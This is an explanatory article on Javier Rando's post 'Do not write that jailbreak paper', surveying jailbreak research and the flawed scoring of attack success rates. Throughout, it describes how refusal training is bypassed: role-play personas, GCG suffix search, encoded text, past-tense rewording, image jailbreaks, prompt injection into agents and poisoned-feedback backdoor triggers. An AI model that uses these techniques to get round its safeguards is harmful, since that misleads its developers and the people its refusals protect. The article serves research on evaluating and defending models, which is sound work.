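# Javier Rando's "Do not write that jailbreak paper"

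## The post and the research it addresses

The security researcher Javier Rando published the blog post *Do not write that jailbreak paper* in 2024. A jailbreak is an input or manipulation that makes a language model give help its developers trained it to refuse. Rando argues that most new jailbreak papers only slightly improve on well-known attacks, and that the field learns little from them. He wants researchers to look for new kinds of weakness or move to harder problems.

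In 2025 the post appeared again, in the blogpost track of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large annual machine-learning conference. In his conference abstract, Rando promises a survey of the jailbreak literature, though the post is short and reads more like an open letter. The version on the conference site in late April 2025 ended with the advice to researchers. The final version adds a section in which Rando sets out alternative views and replies to them.

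Rando makes a broader version of the case in an academic paper with Jie Zhang, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr. The paper covers all of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them. The four presented it at a workshop as *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), then gave it a more pessimistic title for a larger conference, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2026). The two abstracts open with the same sentences.

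Rando's affiliation also changed between those versions, from ETH Zurich to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On an early version of his homepage, he wrote that he had accepted a doctoral place at the ETH AI Center in March 2023, under Tramèr and Mrinmaya Sachan. On a later version, he lists a summer at Meta in 2024 and describes his job at Anthropic as identifying emerging threats to language models. Much of his published work consists of attacks. He and his co-authors attacked the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, and later planted hidden jailbreak triggers in models by poisoning the human feedback used to train them. He also co-wrote a 2023 paper on role-play jailbreaks, which is close to the kind of paper the post asks people to stop writing.

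### Refusal training and what a jailbreak does to it

Developers train a chat model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across much of the public internet, including whatever it contains about chemistry, malware and fraud. In fine-tuning, developers train the model on a far smaller set of examples and human judgements so that it answers questions usefully. Refusal training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. EPFL's *Can we convince AI to answer harmful requests?* (2024) describes how developers guide the model towards responses that people judge safe and towards refusing enquiries that might do harm. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely.

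Fine-tuning changes which reply is likely, but it is not designed to delete what the model learned in pre-training. When someone plainly asks how to build a bomb, an apology becomes much more likely than instructions, but the knowledge can stay in the weights, the numbers that make up the model. Researchers have tried to remove such knowledge, an approach called unlearning. Rando and colleagues warn that a model that no longer produces information may still hold it. They also point to attackers who have bypassed refusal by altering the model itself, either by fine-tuning it again or by removing some of its weights.

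In his post, Rando treats refusal as a security feature and a jailbreak as a way past it. The word comes from iPhone owners who "jailbroke" the operating system to reach features Apple had closed off. Developers can use jailbreaks to test how well refusal holds up. Rando adds that jailbreaks can also test, more broadly, how well anyone can make a model behave as intended.

Whether a jailbreak matters depends on who might use it. Security researchers describe that attacker in a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) separate the attacker's goal from three kinds of capability: what the attacker knows about the system, how far they may change the input, and how much computation they can use. Knowledge ranges from white-box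 access, where the attacker can inspect the model and its defences, to black-box access, where the attacker may only be able to send text and read the replies.

This research earlier focused on image classifiers, for which threat models were clearly defined. A typical attacker could change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is hard to see, and succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong label. Someone attacking a chat model can type anything and succeeds if the output is "harmful", a term the field has not formally defined.

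### Scoring an attack

The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests on which a judge decides that the attack worked. An attack that draws harmful answers to 60 of 100 test requests has a rate of 60%. The calculation is simple, but researchers have to make choices about both numbers in it.

Early jailbreak papers counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no stock refusal phrases. Most researchers now use another language model to judge success. Rando and colleagues object that many of these automated judges still count any reply that is not a refusal, even if it contains nothing harmful. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) uses a stricter rule, counting a jailbreak only if at least four of five judges find the output harmful.

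The same study calculates the success rate per attempt rather than per distinct request, which can change the figure a great deal. Suppose an attack works on one try in ten, whatever the request, and each try is independent. Its success rate per attempt is 10%. If the attacker gets ten tries at each request, the attack will succeed at least once on about 65% of requests. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work in which the target model's size, its standing instructions and the attacker's budget also affected the result, and adds that variants of a single attack can produce different results.

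An attack's success rate also depends on the model it targets. In the red-team study, one persuasion attack succeeded on 0.42% of attempts against Anthropic's Fable 5, 3.00% against Opus 4.8 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1. A gain of five percentage points, the kind of result Rando complains about, is smaller than the spread between those models.

A low attack success rate needs careful interpretation when the attack wasn't designed to beat the target's defence. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one doesn't rule out weaknesses that a better-informed attacker might exploit. An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence, using knowledge of how it works. Researchers on image classifiers came to insist on such attacks after a decade of improvised defences. Schwinn and colleagues recount that later tests exposed most of those defences as flawed, often with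 standard attacks that already existed when the defence came out.

### From hand-written prompts to attacks written by models

The first jailbreaks of chat models were prompts that people wrote by hand and shared online. *Do Anything Now* (2024) collected 1,405 of them from December 2022 to December 2023 and traced them to 131 communities. Some were very crude, and Rando recalls that telling a model never to refuse could be enough. The early papers on these prompts were the first to show that simple changes to the input could defeat refusal training.

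In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which replaced writing jailbreaks by hand with an automatic search. GCG looks for a string of text that defeats refusal when an attacker adds it to a harmful request. The search runs on a model with open weights because it uses the model's gradients, the signals that guide training, to choose which changes to the string to try. It also needs a target that a computer can calculate. Harmfulness isn't one, so GCG uses the probability that the reply opens with a phrase of agreement. A language model generates each piece of text based on what came before, so a reply that begins by agreeing will often go on to comply.

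The strings mostly look like gibberish but, surprisingly, those found by searching on an open model also worked on closed commercial ones. Willison (2023), a programmer who writes a widely read blog on language models, tried one of the published strings on ChatGPT that same week, and it worked as described. Zou and colleagues reported a best success rate of 46.9% against OpenAI's GPT-4 but only 2.1% against Anthropic's Claude 2. They suspected that this gap was weak evidence about Claude 2's defences, because they had searched on Vicuna, an open model trained partly on output from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and strings that worked on Vicuna might work better on OpenAI's models. Newer models resist GCG's strings better, according to *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026).

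Searching over text is also slow. An attacker can only replace a word with another word, not adjust it slightly like a pixel, and Rando and colleagues judge the resulting search to be close to random. Human attackers were still beating the automated methods when Schwinn and colleagues reviewed the field in early 2025.

Another way to automate jailbreaks was to have one language model write attacks on another. These attacks read as ordinary language, and the attacker needs only black-box access to the target. Work on this approach has continued. The Center for AI Safety's *Diffusion LLMs for Adversarial Attack Generation* describes a small open model whose jailbreaks worked on 53% of harmful goals against OpenAI's GPT-5, compared with 13% for the next best automated method.

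Rando co-wrote an early paper that took this approach. *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (Shah, Feuillade-Montixi et al., 2023) steered models into playing a character who would go along with a harmful request. People had been doing this by hand, which the team estimated took one to four hours per successful attack. The team used GPT-4 to write the prompts, which took under $3 and ten minutes for each category of harm. They withheld the prompts and warned the companies concerned before publishing.

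The test covered 43 categories of content that providers forbid, with one request for each. Every model answered each request 20 times without the attack and 45 times with it, for totals of 860 and 1,935 answers per model. GPT-4 also acted as the judge.

| Model | Harmful answers without the attack | Harmful answers with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.4% | 61.0% |
| GPT-4 | 0.23% | 42.5% |
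| Vicuna-33B | 0.23% | 35.9% |

The abstract gives the GPT-4 result as a 185-fold increase. That multiple depends on very few answers, because the starting rate of 0.23% is only two harmful answers out of 860. One more would have cut the multiple to about 122. The 42% figure is more reliable, though probably too low. When Shah and colleagues checked the judge against 300 answers they had labelled themselves, it was usually right when it called an answer harmful but missed about a third of the harmful ones. The method also worked better with human help than when fully automatic. When a person spent 10 to 30 minutes adjusting the model's drafts, the team got harmful answers to almost all the requests they tried.

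The Claude 2 row is relevant to the earlier puzzle about GCG. Role-play worked on Claude 2 about 61% of the time, while GCG's strings had worked about 2% of the time. The two teams used different requests and judges, so the exact difference isn't meaningful, but the gap is far too wide for the low GCG score to have meant that Claude 2 was robust. Shah and colleagues drew the same conclusion.

By the time Rando wrote the post, researchers had also published jailbreaks based on encoded text, very long inputs, and conversations that begin innocently and escalate. Role-play jailbreaks had drawn the most papers, and Rando names improvements to them as the most common example of work that uncovers nothing new. His own role-play paper dates from November 2023, when using a model to write the jailbreak prompts was still new. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, he counts this kind of automation,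 along with GCG, among the "fundamentally new approaches" that made the early papers worthwhile.

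## Rando's argument and his advice to researchers

Rando's argument starts from the use of jailbreaks as tests of refusal. A test is worth running when nobody knows the result in advance. Developers learned from the first role-play jailbreaks that a model that refused a plain request would often grant it inside a story. They learn much less from a later attack with a better story and a higher success rate, because they already knew not to trust refusal in fiction, and the new figure doesn't help them find where else refusal might fail.

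The same goes for showing that an old jailbreak works again after a developer has blocked it. A developer can train a model to refuse one known jailbreak without removing the weakness behind it, so researchers should expect a slightly altered version to work. Rando compares this to whack-a-mole.

Rando therefore wants researchers to decide, before they start, whether they expect to find a new vulnerability that helps explain how security fails, or only a better way to exploit an old one. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, he calls the second kind of project "not very interesting academically". It also takes time away from harder problems, where he thinks the same researchers are more likely to find something that matters.

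*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a curated collection of 258 jailbreak papers from 2022 to 2024 and more than 200 catalogued attacks. Those figures show that the literature is large, but not how many of the papers repeat one another, and Rando gives no count either. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses 17 attacks to represent the field in its comparison across nine models. That suggests considerable overlap, though a sample of 17 can't prove that the rest are duplicates.

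### A contest for higher scores

Rando complains that jailbreaks have become a new ImageNet competition. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and for years research teams competed to classify them with the fewest errors. It became a "gold standard" for judging models, in the words of another post on ICLR Blogposts. Rando means that jailbreak researchers now compete for slightly higher attack success rates and have stopped asking what the gains teach them.

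This comparison is a little unfair to ImageNet. Every team in that contest classified the same pictures under the same scoring rule, so a lower error rate meant a better classifier, at least on those pictures. The contest also gave deep neural networks their breakthrough in 2012. Jailbreak researchers have no shared test like this, so their results may not even show which attack is better. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, argue that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable scoring can make it impossible to compare attacks fairly. Rando and colleagues add that companies often update closed models without saying so, so two teams may test different systems under the same name.

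Rando cites GCG, the automatic search method from 2023, as evidence that the small gains have little value. Other researchers have published improved versions, but the field still uses the original to test robustness. If jailbreaks are evaluation tools, improvements that evaluators don't use are perhaps not worth much.

But evaluators may keep an old test because they know it well and can compare the results with earlier papers, or they may be making a mistake. A defence that stops the original GCG could still fail against a stronger version, and someone who has just built a defence has little incentive to look for one. In that case the improved attacks were useful and the evaluators were lax, which would support what Rando says about poor defence papers better than what he says about attack papers.

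### The lesson from buffer overflows

Rando uses the history of the buffer overflow, a classic software vulnerability, as a model for how the field should behave. A program sets aside a block of memory, called a buffer, to hold some input. If the program doesn't check the input's length, an input that is too long spills into adjacent memory, where the program may keep the address of the instruction it should run next. An attacker who overwrites that address can take control of the program.

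"Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit" explained buffer overflow attacks in 1996. Rando says the work that mattered afterward found new ways to exploit the weakness or defend against it, and that researchers didn't write hundreds of papers on yet another buffer overflow.

His main example of a new exploit is the "return-into-libc" attack. In earlier attacks, the intruder put code in the input and made the program run it. Defenders could respond by forbidding the program to run anything in the memory where input was stored. Return-into-libc avoided this restriction by making the program run code already in its standard library. Stricter enforcement could not stop it, because the attacker no longer needed to supply any code.

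The defences Rando lists are general in the same way, since they can all work without anyone knowing which line of the program contains the mistake. A stack canary is a value placed between the buffer and the stored address, so that an overflow has to overwrite the canary first and the program can detect the damage. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) moves parts of the program around in memory, so it is harder for an attacker to know where to redirect the program. Control-flow integrity restricts the program to jumps that its design allows.

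Rando simplifies the history of buffer overflows. The textbook chapter *Buffer Overflow Attack* begins with the Morris worm of 1988, eight years before the paper that Rando treats as the starting point. The defences also didn't eliminate overflows, and the textbook *Dive into Systems* mentions more recent ones in Skype, Android and Google Chrome. Security researchers kept finding such bugs, but they could report one to the software's maker without writing an academic paper about it. These corrections don't undermine Rando's point, which is about what deserves a paper.

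Later academic work on overflows also fits his advice well. One attack, blind return-oriented programming, defeated canaries and ASLR together on servers that restart after a crash, without needing a copy of the program. Earlier attacks had generally needed one, so this was a new threat model as well as a new technique.

#### Where the analogy breaks down

The post's advice depends on telling new weaknesses from old ones, and the biggest difficulty is deciding what counts as new. With software, an analyst can trace an exploit and identify the step that a defence failed to block. Researchers can rarely do that for a jailbreak. Rando treats role-play and encoded text as separate weaknesses, but both might work because refusal training covered only some of the ways people can phrase a request. If so, they exploit the same weakness, and a third disguise would too. Rando and colleagues concede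 that there is no clear standard for which prompts count as "valid" or "novel" attacks.

Language models also have no equivalent of the stack canary. Rando and his co-authors see little hope of principled defences while researchers can't formally define harm or limit what an attacker may type. Existing methods include training on known attacks, adding a separate classifier to catch harmful text, and randomly altering the input, but none gives a calculable level of security. New kinds of software exploit helped defenders learn what a general defence had to cover, but new kinds of jailbreak may not be as useful.

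A successful software exploit also tends to work every time, while most attacks on language models work only some of the time, according to slides from *LLM Guardrails Security*, a tutorial at the computational linguistics conference ACL 2025. An attack's success also depends on the request, so one that fails to produce hate speech may succeed with a different request. A large rise in success rate can therefore matter in practice even when the weakness is old, and the history of buffer overflows offers little guidance about how large the rise must be.

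Image classifiers also differ from ordinary software in a way that supports Rando's argument. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, his co-author Carlini recalls how easy it was to attack them. An attacker could use gradient descent, the same procedure that trains the model, to find inputs that fooled it. Nobody can do that to an ordinary compiled program, so people have to hunt for its bugs one at a time. Yet researchers who could find attacks on classifiers almost at will still struggled to build defences that worked, so having many attacks was clearly not enough.

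### What makes an attack paper worth writing

In the final version of the post, on ICLR Blogposts, Rando expects a jailbreak paper at a major conference to break a system that someone claims is robust, using test requests that the system's own policy forbids. A model hasn't failed if it answers a question its developer never wanted it to refuse. Rando also doubts that results from a model without serious refusal training will carry over to one that has it.

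His example of a suitable target is Circuit Breakers, a 2024 defence that acts on a model's internal representations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and is meant to interrupt harmful output as it forms. Its makers presented it as robust, so an attack that systematically got past it would show researchers that a specific claim was wrong.

Rando also tells authors not to iterate on known weaknesses. Researchers already know that role-play and encoded prompts can work, so they don't need another fictional scenario or encoding. He does consider some recent attacks new, including latent-space interventions, in which the attacker directly changes the model's internal activations. These attacks require access to the model itself, and they test whether refusal survives tampering with the computation behind it, which no rewritten prompt can test.

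Finally, he encourages work on new threat models, especially those that new products introduce. He names agents, which act on a user's behalf, and fusion models, which process images and text together. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or email that an agent reads, which is known as prompt injection. Rando and colleagues point out that success is often easier to judge with prompt injection than with a jailbreak. If the attacker wanted the agent to send an email, researchers can check whether it did. But the test needs a realistic set of tools and tasks, which takes a lot of work to build.

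Rando had worked on fusion models himself. These models turn an image into tokens, the same kind of discrete units they use for text. The conversion blocks the gradients that an attacker would normally follow to adjust an image little by little. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) let the gradients through by replacing the conversion with a smooth approximation while searching for a jailbreak image.

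On Meta's Chameleon models, the resulting images drew out harmful information for 72.5% of test prompts. They did better than text attacks that the team had optimised for the same goal, and the search needed a third of the computing power even though it adjusted 50 times as many input tokens. The team also found that Circuit Breakers, a defence trained only on text attacks, could protect against the images. This finding, which the success rate alone would not have shown, suggests that some of what the defence learned applies to more than one kind of input.

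#### An invented example

Rando complains about papers almost exactly like this hypothetical one. A team writes a new role-play scenario and tests it on a chat model already known to be vulnerable to role-play. The old scenario worked on 60 of 100 harmful requests, and the new one works on 65.

The paper fails on each count. Nobody had claimed that the model could resist role-play, the weakness is familiar, and the attacker is still someone typing into a chat window. If the developer doesn't forbid some of the 100 requests, any successes on those don't count.

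The gain may not be real. If the two attacks were equally good and each had one try at its own set of 100 requests, chance alone would produce a gap of five or more successes about half the time. The team would need a little over 700 requests for each attack to bring the 95% margin of error down to five points. Using the same requests for both attacks would probably help, but an unreliable judge could still distort the result. A bigger and better test would settle whether the new scenario works more often, but Rando's objection would remain because readers would still learn only that role-play works.

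The project could still be worthwhile if the team discovered why one story gets past refusal and another doesn't. That would help explain how the safeguard fails, and the five points would hardly matter. By the same reasoning, an attack that works only one time in twenty could be well worth publishing if it used an unfamiliar method against a system that its developer had called secure.

Rando's criteria are harder to apply when they conflict. Suppose a developer claims that a model is robust to role-play in general, and someone then breaks it with role-play. The attack has the right target but exploits an old weakness. Rando's Circuit Breakers example suggests that he would accept the paper if the attack worked systematically, because it would refute a broad claim rather than bypass a narrow patch. Such a result can be informative even if the techniques aren't new. *The Attacker Moves Second*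 broke 12 recent defences by tuning and scaling up general search methods.

Rando and colleagues later offered a simpler test, asking why a paper exists. They accept two reasons for attack research: exposing a real security problem and advancing scientific understanding. The team with the five extra points would struggle to give either reason. Rando and his colleagues want authors to say which reason applies so that reviewers can judge the work accordingly. An attack on a deployed product can be valuable when the possible harm is clear and immediate, even if nobody can measure it precisely.

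### A high bar for defences

Rando is just as wary of weak defence papers. He asks researchers to hold defences to a high standard and to learn from the failed defences for image classifiers.

The position paper he wrote with Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr describes ways in which a defence against jailbreaks can look better than it is. A model that refuses everything will never give a harmful answer, but nobody could use it, so a test has to measure helpfulness as well. The choice of judge can also inflate a defence's score. If the defence filters the model's output with a classifier much like the one that scores the test, it will remove the answers the judge would have marked as harmful and let through those the judge would have missed. The defence then gets a near-perfect score while harmful answers still reach the attacker.

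Some researchers think the bar for defences is already too high. *The Jailbreak Arms Race (And Why Defense Keeps Losing)*, a personal blog post, describes conversations with several people who gave up defence work for this reason. They could spend a year on a defence and see reviewers reject it for not covering every conceivable threat, or spend three months on a new attack and get it accepted. This evidence is anecdotal, but the incentive is easy to believe. The post still supports rigorous testing and objects only when reviewers expect one defence to solve the whole problem.

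Rando's advice is compatible with that. Reviewers can require that a defence be tested with strong attacks on whatever it claims to protect, without requiring it to protect everything. If they also became stricter about attack papers, as he wants, researchers would have less reason to abandon defence work for easier publications.

### Questions for authors and problems to work on instead

Rando thinks researchers should not start new jailbreak projects unless they have a very good reason. He ends the post with questions to help them decide. The one he emphasizes throughout is whether the project is likely to reveal a previously unknown vulnerability.

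Researchers may be poor judges of the value of their own papers. Colleagues told Rando that people tend to believe their paper is the exception, and that reviewers should help assess it. He agrees that this is a problem and suggests that authors talk to outside reviewers and colleagues while they are still choosing a project, when changing course is much easier than after months of experiments.

For researchers who decide against another jailbreak, Rando recommends *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a research agenda led by Usman Anwar, for its hundreds of specific problems. He has an interest in it as the third of its 38 authors. The agenda covers 18 broad challenges, grouped under the scientific understanding of language models, the methods for developing and deploying them, and their effects on society. This scope, which extends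 well beyond attacks, fits Rando's view of the field. He sees jailbreaks as one symptom of a larger problem, which is that nobody knows how to ensure that language models behave as people want.

He also warns readers not to confuse security with safety. Security deals with people trying to make a system fail, while safety includes harm that nobody set out to cause. For example, a model could resist every jailbreak and still give a trusting user dangerous advice.

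Rando's homepage lists his current interests as data poisoning, large-scale testing of models for weaknesses, the offensive abilities models are acquiring, and agent security. He has moved away from the crowded part of the field but still takes the attacker's point of view.

His later work with Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr complicates the advice to look for new areas. New products bring new threat models, but these are often as poorly defined as jailbreaks, or worse. For scientific work, the four recommend narrow problems that researchers can state formally and measure, as they once did for image classifiers by limiting pixel changes. For example, researchers could study jailbreaks in which the attacker may add only a prefix of fixed length. A paper on that problem might examine a familiar weakness in an old kind of model, which would look unpromising by the standards of the 2024 post, but it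 could still produce a result that other researchers can check and build on.

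## Whether small improvements to attacks are worth publishing

ICLR listed *Do not write that jailbreak paper* as a poster, so its reviewers evidently thought the argument was worth discussing, though reviewers for a blog post track can accept a provocative argument without endorsing it. Gwern Branwen's online reading list, the *‘adversarial examples’ directory*, also includes the post among research papers.

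Most of what is known about the reaction to the post comes from Rando himself. In the final version on ICLR Blogposts, he writes that the post had been circulating for some time and had started valuable discussions. He also reports objections from unnamed colleagues. Two of these concern incremental papers, which raise the success rate of a known kind of attack without showing a new weakness.

Rando accepts that authors overrate their own work and need reviewers' help. But reviewers may not be much better than authors at judging it. A conference reviewer sees the project after it is finished, and can check that a score of 65 beats 60 far more easily than whether a weakness is new. If reviewers reward whatever is easiest to check, giving them more influence could prolong the contest for higher scores that Rando wants to end.

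The other objection is that incremental work is valuable because it brings people into the field. A newcomer who writes a modest jailbreak paper learns how to run attacks and read the results, and a larger community with more shared knowledge may eventually produce a breakthrough. Rando largely agrees, but replies that researchers should, where possible, choose problems where their work has more "counterfactual impact", the difference between what happens with their work and what would have happened without it. For example, a team that starts inventing role-play scenarios adds little if twenty others are already doing so.

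That reply works better for experienced researchers than for beginners. Someone with a laptop and a small budget can test a jailbreak, but probably can't build a realistic test of an agent. Still, the objection only shows that people should do such projects, not that each one should become a conference paper. A student could learn many of the same things by reproducing an old attack.

### A contest, or a badly scored contest

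In February 2025, Schwinn and colleagues made the related complaint that too much research is aimed at getting the highest attack success rate on the newest commercial model, and that the field risks "treading water" as a result. They don't cite Rando's blog post, but they cite his later academic paper as concurrent work that found similar problems. Rando thanks one of them, Stephen Casper, for comments on his drafts.

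Their remedy is quite different from Rando's. They want researchers to break the problem into parts that anyone can measure, in one of two ways. One is to test a narrow kind of harm. A program can detect a slur much more reliably than it can decide whether a reply is harmful in general. The other is to replace harm with a stand-in. Developers could train a model to withhold a secret key unless the user enters a particular hidden input, and attackers would try to extract the key. Researchers would know that a successful attack exists and could recognise it without a judge.

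Schwinn and colleagues also want academics to work mainly on open models, which other teams can download and retest. Where commercial models matter, they ask companies to keep fixed versions available to researchers for a guaranteed period. They call for standard benchmarks and public leaderboards, and want reviewers to discourage attacks that have no open implementation. This would at least let reviewers check something besides the size of the gain.

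A leaderboard is a contest, so they disagree with Rando here. He thinks a slightly better attack on a known weakness is uninteresting even if the improvement is real. They think much of the problem is that nobody can tell whether it is real.

Researchers also have a reason to want better attacks of a familiar kind. Worst-case robustness is how well a system withstands the strongest attack allowed, and researchers usually can't calculate it. An attack gives them an upper limit on robustness, because the model is at least as vulnerable as the attack shows. A stronger attack lowers that limit even if it works on the same principle as earlier ones. Schwinn and colleagues think current automated attacks are weak mainly because their search algorithms are weak, and that researchers can improve those algorithms without first settling what counts as harm.

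This is a good argument for publishing small improvements to GCG and similar search methods, but a weaker one for publishing new role-play stories. A better search algorithm can be run against the next model or defence, whereas a story may only work until a developer trains against it.

Schwinn and colleagues concede that narrow problems could draw researchers away from real threats. People found that putting a harmful request in the past tense, or phrasing it politely, could get past most leading models. Rando wants more surprises like these. Automated attacks had not revealed either weakness, and a leaderboard for extracting secret keys would probably have missed them too.

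### When five points mean something

In the invented example of 60 successes against 65, each from a separate set of 100 requests, the standard error of the difference is the square root of (0.60 × 0.40 / 100) + (0.65 × 0.35 / 100), or about 6.8 percentage points. The observed gain is five points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 points worse than the old attack to 18 points better.

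Testing both attacks on the same 100 requests may help, depending on how their successes overlap. If the new attack works on every request where the old one did and on five more, two equally good attacks would produce a result this lopsided only about 6% of the time. If the new attack works on 15 requests where the old one failed but fails on 10 where the old one worked, the gap is still five points, but two equally good attacks would produce a gap at least that large about 42% of the time. Readers who see only the two overall success rates can't tell which case applies.

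Test sets in this field are usually small. Beyer and colleagues put the usual size at 100 to 500 harmful requests, and some teams use only 40 or 50 of them. They also ran GCG against one Llama model with several reasonable choices of chat formatting, character filtering and numerical precision, and the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. A team that re-implements a rival's attack could therefore beat it by well over five points because of a difference in set-up that neither team noticed.

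The number of attempts can matter even more. An attack with a 10% chance of success on each try has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. A paper could therefore give its own attack ten tries and the old attack one, and report 65% against 10% even though the two are equally good.

That calculation assumes that every request is equally easy. If the attack always works on 10 of the 100 requests and never on the other 90, the average is still 10% per try, but the success rate is also only 10% after ten tries. Researchers can't convert a one-try score into a ten-try score without knowing how success varies across requests.

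### Comparing like with like

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and are measured accurately enough to support the comparison. They found published jailbreak comparisons with much the same flaw as comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one.

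In one well-known paper, a method that varies the model's sampling settings scored 89% and GCG scored 31%. The first method produced 392 answers to each request, eight at each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the best, while GCG got one answer. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try gives about a 98% chance of at least one success.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested repeating requests without a jailbreak. They sent a Llama 2 model 160 unchanged requests from the earlier benchmark by Chu and colleagues, 50 times each, with the model's randomness turned up. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 attacks in the benchmark had scored 88% on that model with about as many tries, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but a new attack has achieved little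 if it can't clearly beat repeating the request.

The 83% also overstates how unsafe the model was. Some of the requests labeled harmful were not, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one where complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy.

They exempt research that only aims to prove a weakness exists from most of this criticism, because it needs a convincing example and perhaps no success rate at all. An incremental paper's whole contribution is the claim that one success rate is higher than another. Poor measurement therefore does far more damage to the papers Rando wants to discourage than to the ones he wants to encourage.

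### The judge can decide the winner

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared their paper, *SoK*, with 28 benchmarks, frameworks and surveys and found that 20 evaluated attacks by success rate alone. That rate nearly always comes from an automated judge, as Gao (2026) points out in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge*.

A judge's errors distort comparisons more when its error rates differ between the models or attacks being compared. An attack's expected score is its true success rate times the share of harmful answers the judge catches, plus the rate of harmless answers times the share it wrongly flags. Suppose two models each give harmful answers half the time. On the first model, the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones, for a score of 60%. On the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, for a score of 46%. The second model looks 14 points safer,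 even though the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Chouldechova and colleagues, who give this example, warn that the same bias can arise between two attacks on a single model.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much the choice of judge matters in practice. They ran eight attacks on three small open models, using the same 50 requests each time, and scored the results in three ways. The simplest was the old check for stock refusal phrases. The second used a classifier trained on human preferences. For the third, the Qwen3 language model checked whether the answer refused and rated how specific and convincing it was. Four of the attacks had these average success rates across the three models:

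| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Nested fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under the first two methods and last under the third. When the team read the 50 final answers from one model, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The classifier gave translation a much higher score than Qwen3 did and persuasion a much lower one, so the difference between them wasn't just that one was stricter overall.

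The number of attempts also affected which attack won. On one model, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat the fictional scenario by 64% to 32%. When the team cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one and gave the fictional scenario five answers instead of one, the fictional scenario won by 66% to 16%. The rewriting attack lost starting points as well as attempts, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the reversal came from attempts alone.

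Nguyen and colleagues also sent each unchanged request 100 times to Llama 2. Every request drew at least one answer without a refusal phrase, but the Qwen3 judge found a success for only half of the requests. An informal manual check put the figure at about 42%. The exact percentages may not hold elsewhere, because the models tested are small, two of them date from 2023, and the team neither repeated the whole experiment nor independently validated the Qwen3 judge. But the difference between 96% and 2.7% for one attack is far too large for these limits to explain.

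### One attack, many scores

Many attacks also have settings of their own, and researchers tend to report results for the best ones. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal) examines an attack that teaches the model a private code and then sends the harmful request in that code. The paper tests 36 combinations of settings on 100 requests. Against the open model Mistral-7B, the best combination succeeded on 81% of requests, while the average was about 16%. For every request, at least one combination succeeded.

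The average depends heavily on which settings the team chose to include. Fifteen of the 36 never worked and lower the average, though an attacker would soon stop using them. The combined figure of 100% may be too high, because it allows the attacker 36 tries at each request and some of the extra successes may come from repetition. Even so, a new attack at its best setting could easily beat an old one at an arbitrary setting without being a better attack.

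The results also give defenders a reason to test many variants of an attack together. On Llama 3.1, no single combination worked on more than 17% of requests, but 43% were vulnerable to at least one. A developer who tested only the best combination would have missed most of the vulnerable requests. One thorough study can do this testing better than a series of papers that each announce a new variant.

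### Whether the answers are any use

A higher success rate is also a poor measure of danger if the answers are wrong. Few people can judge whether instructions for a weapon would work, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used questions with known answers. They instructed or fine-tuned models to refuse biology or mathematics questions. They also reworded arithmetic problems to mention bombs or drugs, which a commercial Claude model refused without added instructions or fine-tuning. They then ran eight jailbreaks and checked the answers.

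The jailbreak tax is the share of its original accuracy that a model loses when it answers under a jailbreak. If a model normally gets 90% of questions right and gets 45% right when jailbroken, the tax is 50%. Attempts that end in refusal don't count towards it.

One automated rewriting attack reduced a Llama model's accuracy on school mathematics by 91% in relative terms. The model normally solved about 94% of the problems, but fewer than one in ten of its jailbroken answers were right. Other attacks reduced accuracy very little. One of these, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance, worked on fewer than 20% of the biology questions, but the answers it did get were nearly as accurate as usual. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often an attack succeeded and how much it reduced accuracy.

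The researchers had to make sure that the odd wording alone wasn't confusing the Claude model, so they wrote matching problems about unicorns and potions and kept only those it could solve. Two attacks then got past Claude's refusals more than 99% of the time, and accuracy fell by as much as 26%.

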